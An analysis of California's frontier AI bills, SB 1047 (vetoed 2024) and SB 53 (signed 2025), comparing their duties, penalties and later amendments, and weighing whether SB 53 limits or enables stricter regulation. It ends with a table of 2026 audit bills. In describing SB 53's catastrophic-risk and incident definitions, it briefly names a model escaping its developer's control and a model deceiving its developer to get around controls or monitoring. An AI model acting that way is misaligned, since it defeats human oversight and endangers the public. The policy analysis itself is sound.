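# Did SB 53 settle the frontier AI question in California after the veto of SB 1047?

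## What did SB 1047 demand, and what did SB 53 keep?

State senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, California bills on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. SB 1047 would have made developers take reasonable care against disasters, test their models, hire outside auditors and answer to the state attorney general in court. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, mostly requires developers to publish and report what they do about such dangers. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *California's SB 53*, describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. The law firm DLA Piper, in *California law mandates increased developer transparency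 for large AI models* (2025), expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States when it took effect on 1 January 2026.

There are two competing accounts of how the move from SB 1047 to SB 53 affected California politics. On the ceiling view, SB 53 relieved the pressure to pass anything stronger, such as a testing mandate or a liability rule, because legislators could now point to an existing frontier AI law. On the base view, SB 53 made state oversight of frontier AI normal and gave advocates a law to build on. A testing mandate requires a developer to test its models, or have outsiders test them, to a standard the developer does not set. A liability rule determines when a developer must pay for harm its model causes and who may sue. A transparency rule only requires a developer to publish or report what it does about risk, at whatever level of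 safety it has chosen.

### SB 1047 as passed

Whether SB 1047 applied depended on the size and cost of a training run, not on the developer's revenue. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (single steps of arithmetic) at a cost above $100 million, calculated at average cloud-computing prices. The bill also applied to developers who further trained a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency was to update the operation thresholds by regulation.

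Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which included the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with mass casualties. It also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it. Harm on the same scale counted if a model acting with limited human oversight caused it by doing something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. The definition also covered other grave harms of comparable severity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

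Most of SB 1047's duties applied before a model's release, and several applied before training began. A developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol. The shutdown duty covered only training runs and copies under the developer's control, not copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves. The protocol had to set out a testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and show the attorney general the full one on request.

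Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

SB 1047 was more than a disclosure bill because it required reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law. A developer would have written its own protocol and chosen its own tests, but a court would have made the final decision on whether they were good enough. The bill listed the factors for that decision: the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those used by developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

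From 1 January 2026, SB 1047 would also have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted audit report. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general.

SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue over any violation and seek an injunction, damages and punitive damages. Civil penalties were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. They applied only if the violation had caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. An injunction didn't require any of these, so the attorney general could have gone to court before anyone was hurt. *Gov. Gavin Newsom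 vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) summarised the bill as letting the attorney general hold developers liable if their models caused harm, but the state would also have had to show a breach of the bill's duties. The bill gave injured members of the public no new right to sue, but left their rights under other law unchanged.

The bill's remaining parts would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations, made operators of large computing clusters check the identity of customers buying enough capacity to train a covered model, protected whistleblowers, and begun planning for CalCompute, a public cloud-computing cluster for research. According to a commentary in thezvi, a newsletter that opposed the veto, the required safeguards mostly came down to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That is a fair description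 of much of the bill. The exceptions are the duty of reasonable care, the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the yearly audit. What happened to these three matters to the dispute between the ceiling and base views.

The Assembly approved SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate agreed to the final text by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, as Axios reported in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

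### The veto and the working group

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected chiefly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and would apply stringent standards to large models even for basic tasks. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

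Newsom's veto message supported regulation in principle. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, said that safety protocols must be adopted, and called for severe consequences for bad actors that were "clear and enforceable". He accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not act. He did not mention audits or object in principle to liability. Wiener responded that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers (Michigan Public, 2024).

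Newsom then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group's final report of 17 June 2025 was more open to outside checks than Li's background might have suggested. She had been a vocal opponent of SB 1047 and ran an AI start-up that had raised $230 million, as Fortune (2024) noted.

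*SB 53 (Wiener)*, the 16 July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), quoted the report at length. The group told policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond that of earlier technology such as search engines. It wanted developers to disclose their risk assessments and drew a parallel with tobacco companies, which had withheld what they knew about smoking. It proposed incident reporting that would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. It also observed that existing whistleblower protections often cover only breaches of law, although releasing a model against the company's own safety policy may be dangerous but legal.

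The group considered disclosure insufficient because developers can disclose only what they know, and they do not fully understand the technology or its risks. It therefore called third-party risk assessment "essential for building a more complete evidence base". Outside evaluators far outnumber any company's own team, have more varied backgrounds, and have no commercial tie to the developer. The group also recorded a practical objection from its public consultation that the evaluation field was immature and lacked agreed standards, and that evaluators had trouble getting access to models.

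The experts had reservations about the tools both bills use to set their scope. They thought a computing-power threshold worked best as an easy first filter for companies that might deserve a closer look. They cautioned against generic thresholds based on the developer's size, since a small company can build an influential and risky model, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as the example. They also thought the state should be able to change the numbers in whatever measure it picked and, if necessary, replace the measure itself.

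### SB 53, duty by duty

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the working group had finished. The California Legislature's *SB 53*, the Senate floor analysis, lists three advocacy groups as sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The Senate passed an early version by 37 to 0 in May. The Assembly passed the final version on 12 September with 59 votes in favour, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*, and the Senate concurred the next day by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. SB 53 won eleven more votes in the Assembly than SB 1047 had, but its final Senate tally was almost the same. Both bills passed comfortably, and SB 53's narrower scope mainly helped it win the governor's signature.

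The enacted text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. The definition has no training cost threshold. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

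SB 53 replaces SB 1047's "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft; or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

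SB 53's central duty is that a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework describing how it approaches ten matters. These include the capability thresholds it uses to spot catastrophic risk, the mitigations it applies, its use of third parties, its security for unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its handling of risks from internal use. The law doesn't prescribe what the approach must be, so a developer whose framework described a very limited use of third parties would still comply on that point. Once the framework is published, however, it is binding, and breaking it is an offence in its own right. The developer may revise it, provided it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days. SB 53 is therefore slightly more than a pure transparency rule, because the state can enforce the promises a company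 makes in its framework.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model or substantially modified version of one. Smaller developers need only provide basic product information, such as the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. A system card, the document that companies customarily publish with a model, meets the requirement if it contains this information. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

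A critical safety incident goes to the Office of Emergency Services, the California agency that receives reports under the law, within 15 days of discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or bodily injury
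- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Large frontier developers must also send the same office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the public records law. From 2027, the office must send the legislature and governor an anonymised annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

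SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, federal authorities or their superiors about a breach of SB 53, or about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from catastrophic risk. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

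Nobody else has a private right of action under SB 53. Only the attorney general may seek the civil penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. It applies when a large frontier developer fails to publish or report as required, makes a materially false statement, or departs from its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty doesn't apply to them. SB 53 keeps CalCompute as a planning exercise, which goes ahead only if the legislature funds it.

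The table compares the California Legislature's final text of SB 1047 with SB 53 as enacted.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training cost; large fine-tunes of these | Over 10^26 operations, whatever the cost |
| Developer's revenue | Irrelevant | Full duties only above $500 million a year |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, by listed routes; comparable grave harms | Over 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident by listed routes |
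| Safety document | Protocol in place before training, judged by reasonable care | Published framework; the developer decides the content and must follow it |
| Testing | Required, with records that let others repeat the tests | Describe the approach, summarise the results |
| Release | Prohibited if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | No prohibition; transparency report at release |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Absent |
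| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Absent; disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| Incident reports | 72 hours, to the attorney general | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours to a suitable authority if life is in danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, certain unpaid advisers, corporate officers | Employees who work on critical-incident risk |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the training run's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
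| Other remedies for the state | Injunctions, damages, punitive damages | None in the frontier AI chapter |
| Who may sue | Attorney general; employees, for an injunction | Attorney general; covered employees, over retaliation |
| Changing the scope | Agency regulations, with the board's approval | Department of Technology recommends, legislature decides |
| Computing clusters | Operators must check large customers | Absent |
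| CalCompute | Planned, if funded | Planned, if funded |

Newsom's main written objection to SB 1047 was that it selected models by size, and SB 53 still does. The 10^26 threshold is unchanged, and the new revenue test is the kind of developer-level threshold that the working group had cautioned against. His other complaint was that SB 1047 did not take into account where a system is deployed, and SB 53 doesn't either. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to the use of size in their letter on SB 53, also using DeepSeek as their example. The large changes are in the duties and penalties, which the veto message barely covered beyond the words "stringent standards". The bill Newsom signed is therefore better evidence than his veto message of what he would accept in 2025.

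### What SB 53 lost in the Assembly

For part of the summer of 2025, SB 53 was stronger than the version Newsom signed. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, with Wiener's agreement, added annual audits by independent third parties, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. The committee argued that nobody lets students grade their own exams, and that creating a market for a public good is a proper job for government. These audits were still milder than SB 1047's. They would have begun four years later and checked whether a developer followed its own protocol, while SB 1047's would have checked compliance with duties set by the state.

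The July amendments also required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down and to report an incident when a model first crossed one of their own danger thresholds. They introduced the 24-hour report and lowered the casualty figure in the definition of catastrophic risk from 100 people to 50.

Much of this was gone by 5 September. The committee's second analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), dated 11 September, lists the cuts and explains that they were made to address the opposition's concerns. The enacted law contains no audit duty for 2030 or any other year, and sources that report one are describing the July draft. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million. Contractors, including hired auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses), lost their whistleblower protection.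 Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of risk from internal use, only to send confidential summaries to the state. A new clause barred cities and counties from regulating frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk.

SB 1047 would have let an agency and a board set the computing threshold. The July draft of SB 53 let the attorney general redefine by regulation which developers the law covers. The enacted law replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology to the legislature, so any change in scope needs a new bill.

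The final text of SB 53 is narrower than the July version in several places. The July definition of a dangerous capability included assisting in a cyberattack. The final law counts a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, so that clause doesn't cover an attack that a person carries out with a model's detailed help. The July version made any theft of model weights reportable, but the final law does so only if someone is hurt as a result. The July version also required developers to explain why they were releasing a model and to disclose how much access outside evaluators had and under what constraints. In place of these disclosures, the final law requires developers to report only the extent of the evaluators' involvement.

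The industry did not get everything it asked for. The trade groups wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, and called a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error. The final text has no grace period. The groups also objected to the quarterly internal-use summaries and to special whistleblower rules for one industry, but both stayed in the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright.

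Anthropic, by contrast, moved from cautious support of SB 1047 to full support of SB 53. In its letter, it praised the bill for favouring disclosure over the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates", and said the bill would formalise what Anthropic and many other frontier companies already did. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the approach "very light-touch" and its enforcement much more lenient than SB 1047's. It also noted that the deleted audits had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation. SB 53 followed the group's advice on disclosure, incidents and whistleblowers, but not on independent evaluation, which the experts had called essential. In the bill's findings, the legislature stated that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that further legislation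 may then be needed.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer that had $600 million in revenue last year trains a general-purpose model using 2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of $150 million. After release, the model causes $700 million of damage to infrastructure but injures no one.

SB 1047 covers the model because its training exceeds both 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost. Before training, the developer must have security measures, a shutdown capability and a safety protocol in place. Before release, it must test the model for the risk of critical harm, keep records of the tests and take reasonable care to implement safeguards. It may not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains. It must also undergo an audit every year.

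The damage exceeds the $500 million threshold and would still exceed it after the bill's modest inflation adjustments. Whether it counts as critical harm also depends on how it happened. It counts if the model attacked critical infrastructure or gave someone precise instructions for doing so, or if the model, acting with limited oversight, did something that would be a crime of the required kind if a person did it. If an engineer relied on bad advice from the model, the state would have to argue that the damage was another grave harm of comparable severity.

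The developer has 72 hours to report the event if it meets the bill's definition of a safety incident, such as an autonomous attack or a serious failure of controls. The attorney general can sue if the developer broke one of its duties, for instance by testing carelessly. The civil penalty is at most 10 percent of $150 million, or $15 million, for a first violation and $45 million for a later one. Damages would be added to the penalty and could be far larger. Under the penalty clause, any property damage caused by a violation is enough, even if it falls short of critical harm.

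SB 53 also covers this developer in full, because its model was trained with more than 10^26 operations and its revenue exceeds $500 million. The developer must publish a framework and follow it, issue a transparency report when it releases the model, and send the state its internal-use summaries. It doesn't have to undergo an audit or be able to shut the model down, and it may release the model whatever the test results, unless its own framework forbids that. If its revenue were $400 million, it would only have to publish the short transparency report, report incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, and provide the basic whistleblower protections.

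The $700 million of damage is below SB 53's $1 billion threshold and nobody is hurt, so on the natural reading no catastrophic risk has materialised. The developer would not have to report the event to the Office of Emergency Services unless the model had deceived the developer in the way the law describes. A lawyer might argue that a risk of more than $1 billion materialised in part, and the wording does not quite rule that out. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if the developer broke its framework, withheld a required document or made false statements. If the developer followed a weak framework and described it truthfully, SB 53 provides no penalty, and anyone seeking compensation must rely on other law.

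If a single autonomous cyberattack had caused $1.1 billion in damage, the developer would have had to report it within 15 days, and the maximum penalty would still have been $1 million per violation.

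## What did supporters and critics expect SB 53 to do to later regulation?

Most people who commented on SB 53 in September and October 2025 argued about whether it was a good law. Those who looked ahead mostly discussed other states or Congress, and only a few discussed the next California bill. Their statements still contain most of the reasoning behind both the ceiling view and the base view.

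### The author and the sponsors

Wiener gave no sign that he was planning a stronger bill. Three weeks after the signing, he said on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI law, that he had no specific plans on AI for 2026 (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). He was confident that colleagues would do good work that year, and named several who knew the subject, including Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, and state senators Jerry McNerney and Steve Padilla.

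Wiener described SB 1047 as a liability law, which "didn't fly", and SB 53 as largely a transparency law. He had started SB 53 with the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, and added the disclosure duties after the working group reported. He also said that private rights of action, which let ordinary people sue, are very hard to get through the legislature. He predicted fairly good compliance, with some disputes over redactions. He seems to have given up on liability for the time being and left the question of testing open. He explicitly described SB 53 as a base for later regulation only when discussing CalCompute, saying that the programme had no money yet but that creating it got "our foot in the door".

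Wiener was more definite about a month after SB 53 took effect. He predicted that third-party audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*. Wiener, who was by then running for Congress, also thought it was too soon to judge the law. His prediction implies that Newsom, whose term ends in January 2027, was a bigger obstacle to audits than SB 53.

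The sponsors mostly celebrated. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) described the signing as "concluding a multi-year campaign" for AI safety, which the group had led with Wiener and the other two sponsors. That wording fits the ceiling view, but one phrase in a victory statement is weak evidence of a plan. The group's director, Teri Olle, called the law "a new path forward" in a second statement, published by the Economic Security Project, and said it let Californians hold developers accountable.

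In July, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the youth-led nonprofit Encode, presented the bill as a way to write the companies' voluntary commitments into law (Encode AI). *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reported that after the signing, Encode's spokesman Sunny Gandhi praised the law's adaptability, which he thought would be essential as AI progressed. In these statements, neither Calvin nor Gandhi asked for audits or liability as the next step.

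The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, was more explicit that "more work remains" (Kleinman, 2025). In *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*, Kleinman, who heads the institute's US policy work, called the signing a landmark moment but expected both Republican and Democratic states to keep legislating until strong federal standards existed.

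### The governor's message

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) presented the law as a blueprint for well-balanced AI policy beyond California. He also asked the legislature to align state law with federal standards if the federal government adopted ones at least as protective as SB 53, so that businesses would not face duplicate or conflicting requirements, "all while maintaining the high bar established by SB 53".

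In the message, therefore, Newsom opposed letting federal alignment weaken the law. He gave no sign that he wanted stricter requirements, and he neither mentioned audits, mandatory tests or liability nor ruled them out. In his public statement the same day, he said that the legislation "strikes that balance" between protecting communities and letting the industry thrive. Having called the law balanced, he will find it awkward to sign a much stricter one soon afterwards.

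The leaders of Governor Newsom's working group wrote more cautiously in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that the law "moves us towards" the transparency and "trust but verify" principles of their report. They expected more breakthroughs in AI and wanted policy to keep drawing on scientific review. Their wording leaves room for further steps, such as the outside evaluation that SB 53 left out.

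### Companies and trade groups

Anthropic made the clearest early statement of the view that SB 53 was a base for later regulation. In its endorsement of 8 September, three weeks before the signing, Anthropic (2025) called the bill "a strong regulatory foundation" and suggested three ways to build on it. It said the computing threshold should be only a starting point, because it might miss some powerful models. It also said that developers should have to give more detail about their tests, evaluations and mitigations, and that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changes. The legislature had just removed that power to update the rules from the bill.

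All three would strengthen SB 53 as a transparency rule. Anthropic did not ask for a testing mandate or a liability rule, and it preferred federal regulation to a patchwork of state laws. It argued for SB 53 on the grounds that, without a legal duty, competition might lead developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. The same argument could support a stricter rule if that rule applied equally to every large developer.

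Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). The trade publication GovTech listed Meta and OpenAI among its largest and most vocal opponents, and reported that OpenAI had warned Newsom of duplicative and burdensome requirements. Both companies softened after he signed the bill. Meta called the law "a positive step", and OpenAI was pleased that California had created a path towards "harmonization with the federal government". KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* took Meta's statement as a sign that other developers had come to support Wiener's effort. That reading is generous, since companies often accept laws they can no longer stop, but the change does show that both companies could tolerate this one.

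However, two trade groups that count some of these companies as members, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, urged a veto, Lima-Strong reported. Ahmad Thomas of the Silicon Valley Leadership Group evidently expected more bills, since he said his organisation would keep working with the governor and legislators so that new laws did not unduly burden innovative companies.

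Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, acknowledged that SB 53 had some thoughtful provisions for start-ups. He objected mainly that it regulated how developers build the technology, which he thought would entrench the biggest companies. He wanted the federal government to lead, and reported encouraging talks in Congress about a national standard. GovTech quoted another objection, that SB 53's "biggest danger" was the precedent it set for states to act ahead of Washington. Supporters valued the law for roughly the same reason that some opponents feared it, although opponents of a bill have every reason to exaggerate where it will lead.

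### Critics who found it too weak

Other critics thought SB 53 had given the industry too much. KQED's headline described a law "tailored to meet tech industry tastes". Project Liberty, a technology-policy organisation, titled its 14 October newsletter *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported*, which overstated the companies' support. The organisation suggested that the approach behind SB 53 might prove as influential as the law itself. Legislators elsewhere might write weaker bills from the start if they concluded that a frontier AI bill passes once leading companies can accept it.

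Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reported a complaint that the bar for whistleblower protection was so high that it could discourage employees from coming forward. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* was broadly favourable but raised the possibility that the transparency reports would become boilerplate with little meaningful information. Both objections matter to the view that SB 53 is a base for later regulation, because later bills can draw on its disclosures only if they contain something useful.

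### The argument that SB 53 was a ceiling

The argument that SB 53 would become a ceiling on later regulation starts from the limits on a legislature's time. Few legislators specialise in frontier AI. The policy-tracking firm MultiState counted 1,102 AI-related bills across the states in 2025, of which only about a dozen, in nine states, were AI safety bills of this kind. In California, one senator had written both major bills, SB 1047 and SB 53. If he moved on and the advocacy groups considered their campaign complete, legislators could turn to chatbots for children, jobs or data centres without ever deciding to drop frontier AI.

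SB 53 also gave opponents of a stronger bill new arguments. In 2024 they had to defend having no frontier AI law at all. From 2026 they could argue that the state had already dealt with the problem, or at least that it should see how SB 53 worked before adding to it. The second argument is better, and SB 53's timetable supports it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the first reports to the legislature from the Office of Emergency Services, the attorney general and the Department of Technology are not due until January 2027, so a legislator who wanted official evidence before acting could wait through the whole 2026 session.

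The last part of the argument is that Governor Newsom has reasons not to reopen SB 53. The law was a compromise in which companies accepted disclosure and advocates gave up audits and most of the penalties. Newsom took credit for it in California and offered it as a model for the country. To reopen it, he would have to admit that the balance was wrong and fight the industry again. Legislators know this, so they may drop a provision long before a bill reaches him because they expect a veto.

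This last step is also the hardest to attribute to SB 53. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 when California had no frontier AI law. If he had also vetoed SB 53, he might have been just as unwilling to sign an audit bill in 2026. For the ceiling view to be right, SB 53 must have made him or the legislature less willing to approve such a bill than they would otherwise have been.

In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described a related pattern, the issue-attention cycle. The public discovers a problem with alarm, grows enthusiastic about solving it, learns what a solution would cost, and gradually loses interest. Downs did not treat new legislation as the main cause of this decline, so if concern about AI faded after SB 53, that would not show that the law was responsible. He also observed that institutions created during the enthusiastic phase tend to outlast it and continue to have some effect, which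 is closer to the base view.

### The argument that SB 53 was a base

On the view that SB 53 was a base for later regulation, much of the work of writing a stronger law was done by the end of 2025. California had legal definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and catastrophic risk, an office to receive incident reports, and an attorney general with power to enforce the rules. Legislators could amend these without having to argue for them again. Audits would be the easiest addition, because every large developer must already publish a framework and follow it, and a bill would only have to require an outsider to check whether it does. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 had proposed almost exactly that.

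The coalition was in place too. KQED reported that more than 20 technology and youth-safety groups had written to Newsom in support of SB 53, and the committee listed labour and civil society organisations among the supporters. A campaign can keep its members and donors more easily after a win than after a loss. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that the fight over SB 1047, which ended in a veto, had been exceptionally painful and had lost him some supporters.

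Companies had accepted that the state may regulate how they handle catastrophic risk. They could still object that a later requirement was too costly or badly designed, but it would be harder to argue that California should not regulate the field at all. A developer that already pays for outside testing might even welcome a rule that forces its competitors to do the same.

Finally, the disclosures could supply evidence for the next bill. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, said that SB 53 would provide the evidence needed for informed policy decisions about AI. His statement appears in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September 2025 collection of supporters' statements from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Brookings centred its reading of the law on the same idea, that California had begun with structured transparency to build the evidence base for future regulation. If one developer's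 report revealed inadequate testing, or two developers set very different thresholds for the same danger, advocates could show the documents to a legislative committee.

The hope that SB 53's reports will supply evidence for later regulation is probably the least certain part of the case for the law as a base to build on, though it is also the most attractive. Vague reports would give advocates of further regulation little to use, and reassuring ones would help their opponents. Incident reports may be sparse, because three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report require actual harm. The frameworks and model reports that developers must publish from January 2026 are likely to matter sooner than anything the state compiles.

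The view that SB 53 is a base for later laws is also stronger for testing than for liability. SB 53 sets requirements that an auditor could check. It contains no rule on compensation that a later bill could extend, and Wiener's office promoted it as imposing no new liability for harm caused by AI systems. SB 53 could therefore help later testing laws pass and still be as far as California goes on liability.

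### What each view predicts for California

Neither set of advocates wrote down a test in advance, but the mechanisms imply different things about the period after the signing.

| What to look at | If SB 53 was a ceiling | If SB 53 was a base |
|---|---|---|
| Bills introduced | Few testing mandates or liability rules for frontier models; authors turn to other AI topics | Several, drafted as amendments to SB 53 or with its definitions |
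| Bills passed and signed | Mandates fail, or shrink to more disclosure | At least one duty to meet a standard that the developer does not set |
| Use of SB 53 in debate | Opponents, committees or the governor cite it as a reason to stop or wait | Authors cite its gaps, or what its disclosures revealed, as a reason to go on |
| Company positions | SB 53 is the most they will accept | Some large developers support outside checks or stronger duties |
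| Public concern and advocacy | Concern loses urgency; groups move to other work | Concern holds up; the coalition stays together and asks for more |

The best evidence would be what decision-makers said at the time. A veto message that cited SB 53 as sufficient would strongly support the view that it set a ceiling on later regulation. A signed audit law built on SB 53's framework would do the same for the view that it was a base for more. If a mandate passed with no connection to SB 53, that would show only that any ceiling could be exceeded.

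A large number of new bills in 2026 would be weak evidence of SB 53's effect on later regulation, because 2026 is the second year of a two-year legislative session. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) noted in *California Tech Legislation Roundup* that legislators had held several technology bills over to the second year and that Newsom had vetoed six others that autumn. Many AI proposals would have come back whatever happened to SB 53.

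Good compliance also fits both views, because opponents of a mandate can say the law is working and supporters can say companies have shown they can handle regulation. Trade-group opposition is no more informative, since these groups opposed both SB 1047 and SB 53. A preference for federal rules doesn't distinguish the views either. Anthropic wanted to build on SB 53 and Andreessen Horowitz disliked it, yet both said they preferred federal rules.

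High poll numbers are weak evidence too. Wiener said statewide support for SB 1047 had approached 80 percent, including in polling that supporters and opponents ran jointly. Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. Frazier doubted that such polls mean much when few respondents know the subject. A change in how urgently voters want action would be more informative than another large majority for safety rules.

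A serious accident would make it harder to tell which view was right, because both allow that a shock can produce new law. On the ceiling view, the shock overcomes the reluctance that SB 53 created, while on the base view it gives a prepared coalition its opening. The resulting bill's text, and how quickly legislators could write it, would be better evidence than its passage.

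## What happened to testing and audit bills in California's 2026 session?

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In that year's legislative session, no bill to make frontier developers test their models or undergo outside audits for catastrophic risk seems to have made progress. The legislature instead passed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set rules for AI auditors but don't require any developer to hire one. It also passed SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, AI programs that people talk to for company. Newsom signed all three in September.

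Wiener said in February that frontier audits could return under California's next governor, which suggests he did not expect them that year. He was speaking at the State of the Net conference in Washington, where he also recommended SB 53 as a national standard, Broadband Breakfast reported. He was running for Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress, so he might no longer be in the state legislature to write an audit bill.

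### The bills of the session

*SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dated 1 July, is the closest thing to an official inventory. It lists the California bills from the previous two years that proposed independent audits of AI systems, and concludes that none had yet become law with an audit requirement in it. The table gives the committee's list and adds the September signing of SB 1119.

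| Bill and author | Who would have faced an audit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (Wiener) | Large frontier developers | Audit clause cut; signed in 2025 |
| SB 243 (Padilla) | Companion chatbot operators | Audit clause cut; signed in 2025 |
| AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) | Developers of companion chatbots for children | Audit clause cut; vetoed in October 2025 |
| SB 503 (Weber Pierson) | Developers of AI for health care | Audit clause cut; on the Assembly floor in July 2026 |
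| AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) | Developers of systems that help make important decisions about people | Audit clause kept; on the Senate floor in July 2026 |
| AB 2023 (Wicks, Bauer-Kahan) and SB 1119 (Padilla) | Companion chatbot operators | SB 1119 signed on 10 September 2026 |

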